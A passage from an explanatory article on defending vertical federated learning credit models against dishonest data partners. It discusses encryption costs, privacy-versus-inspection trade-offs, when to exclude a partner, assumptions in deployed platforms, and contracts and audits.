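| Logistic regression, 100,000 | 0.3 | 128 | 67 |
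| Logistic regression, 10 million | 28 | 12,754 | 2,267 |
| Boosted trees, 100,000 | 6 | 198 | 206 |
| Boosted trees, 10 million | 1,170 | 9,499 | 1,112 |

On one machine, logistic regression took more than 400 times as long with protection as without it. The cluster was slightly faster on the largest tree model, probably because it spread the work over 80 cores. *Accelerating Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) reports that first compressing the features reduced the computation due to encryption on FATE by 22% to 41%. Even if encryption accounted for all of the 128 seconds in the first row, a 41% reduction would leave about 76 seconds.

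None of these times includes a check for false data, so a bank that wants both encryption and a Byzantine defence has to add the time the defence takes.

### Privacy against inspection

A server that filters embeddings has to read them, and the reconstruction attacks described earlier show how much readable embeddings can give away. Liu and colleagues rank VFL protocols by how much they hide. Each level hides more of what the bank could otherwise have checked:

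| Protocol level | What stays readable | What the bank could check |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Every embedding and gradient | Each party's embedding for each customer |
| Standard | Totals over a batch, but no transmitted embedding | Whether a total looks odd |
| Enhanced | Only the trained models | Its own model and the predictions |
| Strict | Only the predictions | The predictions |

Liu and colleagues conclude that cryptography generally fails against backdoors because it preserves the outcome of the computation. They note that the gradient-replacement backdoor still works under homomorphic encryption. A bank that hides more by moving from the basic to the enhanced level therefore can no longer use its detector but is still exposed to backdoors.

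Some ways of hiding embeddings add little computing time or traffic. One is secure aggregation, in which parties add random masks that cancel out in the total. Suppose two companies have outputs of $-0.4$ and $0.3$ and agree on a mask of 5. The first adds it and the second subtracts it, so they send $4.6$ and $-4.7$. The bank adds these and gets the correct total, $-0.1$, without learning either output. *Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2023) found that masking and the encryption of customer IDs made up a relatively small part of the computing time and traffic. *Secure Vertical Federated Learning Under Unreliable Connectivity* (2023) measured a system with homomorphic encryption and found that the encryption dominated the computation.

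But if the first company lies and sends $7.6$, the total becomes $2.9$. The bank may notice that this is unusually high, but it can't tell which company is responsible. With a single company, masks don't even provide privacy, because the bank can subtract its own output from the total.

The bank could also run its check on encrypted embeddings. Suppose it expects the embedding $\hat h$ and wants to reject the company's $h$ if the two are too far apart. The squared distance is

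$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2-2\,\hat h^{\top}h+\lVert\hat h\rVert^2.$$

The bank knows the last term. With Paillier encryption, it can calculate the middle term without decrypting $h$, since it only has to multiply encrypted numbers by known ones and add the results. It can't square encrypted numbers, so the company has to supply the first term and prove it is correct. The two firms then need another protocol to compare the distance with a threshold without revealing it. A check like VFLIP's would be even harder, because the bank can't read the other parties' embeddings either and the autoencoder has many non-linear steps.

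Researchers in horizontal federated learning have greatly reduced the computation and traffic that encrypted checks require. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) uses Paillier encryption only for the Byzantine check during aggregation. This took over 500 times less computation and 6 times less traffic than ShieldFL, an earlier scheme with equivalent privacy. Compressing the gradients reduced computation by a further factor of 25 to 35 and traffic by a further factor of 17.

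The saving from compression would mostly disappear in VFL. The method still works at a compression ratio of 0.0001, which turns a gradient of a million numbers into 100, but an embedding of 16 numbers leaves little to compress. The defence also takes more time and traffic if the bank can't trust whoever runs the check. In *MUDGUARD* (2022), another horizontal scheme, defending against malicious servers took more of both than defending against merely curious ones, because of the extra steps that verify the results.

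Two parties that hold the same field can compare their values without revealing them. *Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) describes a fraud-detection system for a payment network and its banks. The network uses a private matching protocol to check whether its address for a customer matches the one held by the customer's bank. This is the two-copy check described earlier, which detects a conflict but can't resolve it. Abadi and colleagues use it to find suspicious customers and assume the banks report honestly.

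The same system shows how privacy protection can hide dishonesty. Each bank marks some accounts as suspicious and adds noise to these flags before sharing them. With a simple form of noise and a privacy parameter $\epsilon$ of 1, an honest bank reverses about 27% of its flags at random. A dishonest bank could reverse flags of its choice, and nobody could prove from a single flag that it had lied.

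### When to leave a party out

The defence with the least overhead may be to exclude the suspect party. Whether that makes sense depends on how much the party's features add to the model, how much damage it can do and how often it is likely to attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's model is 80% accurate on its own records and 84% accurate with an honest company. When the company sends false embeddings, accuracy falls to 50%. A defence raises this to 75% but lowers accuracy to 82% when the company is honest. If the company falsifies a share $p$ of its embeddings, the average accuracy in per cent is

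- $84-34p$ with the company and no defence,
- $82-7p$ with the company and the defence,
- $80$ without the company.

The bank does best without a defence if $p$ is below about 7%, and with the defence if $p$ is between 7% and 29%. Above 29%, it should leave the company out.

If the company added only one point of accuracy, the defence would remove more accuracy than the company added. The defended model would be 79% accurate even without an attack, so the bank would do better alone. Filters commonly reduce accuracy by two or three points, so this comparison should rule out many weak partners.

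Average accuracy understates the danger from a company that sells loan approvals, because the company deliberately causes errors that are expensive for the bank. Suppose the company's features earn the bank \$20 per application on 10,000 applications a year, or \$200,000 in total. If each false approval costs the bank \$10,000, then 20 of them cancel the gain. Those 20 are 0.2% of all applications, far below the thresholds above.

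The parties that are easy to leave out tend to be less dangerous. Qiu and colleagues' attacker generally needed a substantial share of the features, or a few very informative ones, to control predictions. A company that holds either is also the one the bank most needs to keep.

The bank also has to measure what each party adds. With one partner, it needs only one extra model, trained on the bank's own records. With several, it could leave out each in turn, but then two companies with the same information would both appear to add nothing. Shapley values handle this better, although Liu and colleagues consider them too demanding for many real cases. A party can also inflate its apparent importance to earn a larger reward. Wu and colleagues, in their study of VFL in practice, call this contribution fraud and know of no complete defence.

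It is easiest to leave a party out before training starts, since removing it later usually means rebuilding the system. A bank that trains a fallback model on its own records from the start can switch to it at any time, even if the company sends nothing. Some methods in Liu and colleagues' survey make such a model more accurate by training it to imitate the joint one. This is risky for a bank that suspects its partner, because the fallback may also reproduce errors that the partner caused.

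### What deployed systems assume

It isn't clear how many companies use VFL. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the number of commercial projects had grown significantly. Their examples include advertising systems at ByteDance, JD, Tencent and Huawei, and risk models at WeBank. In 2025 Wu and colleagues, one of whom works at WeBank, wrote that very few systems had reached real-world use and that VFL algorithms were not ready for widespread deployment. Neither survey gives a count. They may differ partly because a company can announce a successful project without keeping it in production.

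FATE can connect more than 30 companies at once, but two-party projects remain the most common kind. Over 300 corporations had joined its user community by 2021, though members don't necessarily run VFL systems.

The stated threat models are mild. In the FATE paper, Liu and colleagues assume that every party is "honest-but-curious": it follows the protocol but may try to learn other parties' data. SecretFlow, another open-source platform, warns in *Vertically Federated XGB (SecureBoost)* that the method isn't provably secure and that known attacks can leak data. The warning doesn't mention false data. When data security matters, SecretFlow recommends a version based on secure multi-party computation, which needs less processing power but more bandwidth and is often slower.

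Researchers also tend to assume that parties follow the protocol. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 21 of its 22 cryptographic schemes as protection against such parties. The exception is the 2019 system based on SPDZ. The count of 21 is slightly too high, because it includes Pivot, which has an extension for malicious parties. *VAFL* (2026), a recent method for training VFL models without gradient descent, considers parties that pool what they have observed, but its threat model still does not cover arbitrary deviations from the protocol.

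Wu and colleagues reviewed 23 VFL algorithms and found that all of them addressed data privacy, but only six (26%) addressed model security. At least five of those six papers present attacks, such as VILLAIN, BadVFL and the hijacking attack by Qiu and colleagues, rather than defences.

Detecting financial crime is a natural use for VFL because the payment network sees the transactions and the banks see the accounts. *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (2023) combines vertical learning between the network and the banks with horizontal learning across the banks. Abadi and colleagues designed Starlit for a similar arrangement and tested it on about four million rows of synthetic data from a major payment organisation. It won a joint first prize in a contest run by the UK and US governments. Starlit can cope with banks that drop out, but it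 assumes that the network, the banks and the outside firm that collects the flags are all honest but curious. That is a strong assumption here, since a criminal who wants to hide a transaction has a reason to bribe or hack a bank.

More recent banking trials are larger but probably not vertical. Swift (2025), the interbank messaging network, ran a trial with 13 banks on ten million artificial transactions. The joint model was twice as effective at detecting fraud as a model trained at a single institution. According to Finextra's *Swift and top banks test use of AI and data sharing*, the model is sent to each bank to train on local data, which suggests the banks held the same kinds of features. Neither this trial nor Starlit's shows how VFL performs when a participant lies about real customers.

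### What the lack of incidents shows

Wu and colleagues base their discussion of malicious participants on attacks from research and report no case from a deployed system, so their paper provides little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

Suppose 20 companies had each run a VFL system for a year, and that every attack became public. If each system had a 14% chance of being attacked that year, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them was attacked. So a year with no attacks on any of the 20 systems would not rule out an annual attack rate of 14%.

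Many attacks would stay hidden. Replayed embeddings look genuine, and applicants who are wrongly refused never get the chance to show that they would have repaid. Firms that do discover an attack may prefer to settle it privately. If each of 20 systems had a 50% chance of being attacked, and only one attack in ten became public, there would still be a 36% chance that no attack on any of them became public.

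### Contracts and audits

Most VFL projects involve a few firms that know one another, and contracts may protect them better than any of the defences in the table. Liu and colleagues point out that the partners usually come from different industries, such as a bank and a retailer, and so tend to cooperate instead of competing. The partners are also identifiable and have assets and reputations to lose. A contract can require them to sign every embedding, keep the records behind it and allow audits.

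Suppose the financial company handles 10,000 applications a year and sells 50 false approvals for \$2,000 each, earning \$100,000. At the end of the year, an auditor picks 1% of the applications at random and recomputes the embeddings from the company's stored records. The sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 50 false approvals. If the contract sets a penalty of \$1 million, the expected penalty is about \$400,000, which is more than the company earns by cheating.

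Such an audit adds little overhead during training and prediction. A typical digital signature takes 64 bytes, as much as the embedding, so signing each embedding would double what the company sends, but signing whole batches would add almost nothing. The audit also eases the conflict between privacy and inspection, because the auditor can work inside the company and the bank never sees the records. But the auditor only compares the embeddings with the company's own files, so an invented portfolio would pass, as it would with a proof of computation.

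Relying on a contract also assumes that someone at the company decides whether to cheat and fears the penalty. A party can be Byzantine without either being true. An intruder who controls the company's machines loses nothing when the company pays, and an employee who takes a bribe may expect to leave before the audit. If a database column is shifted by accident, nobody has chosen to cheat, so there is no decision for a penalty to deter. Penalties can still give the company a reason to spend more on security and testing, but they can't prevent every failure.

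Accidental faults are easier to handle because they don't adapt to the bank's checks. If a shifted column puts postcodes where portfolio values should be, the embeddings will probably change abruptly for all applicants at once, and a simple comparison with last month's figures may reveal the fault. Intruders are harder to catch because they can use the company's own bottom model to produce plausible embeddings and limit the attack to a few applicants. The contract helps the bank only after the damage is done, and only if the bank discovers the attack and the company can afford to pay.
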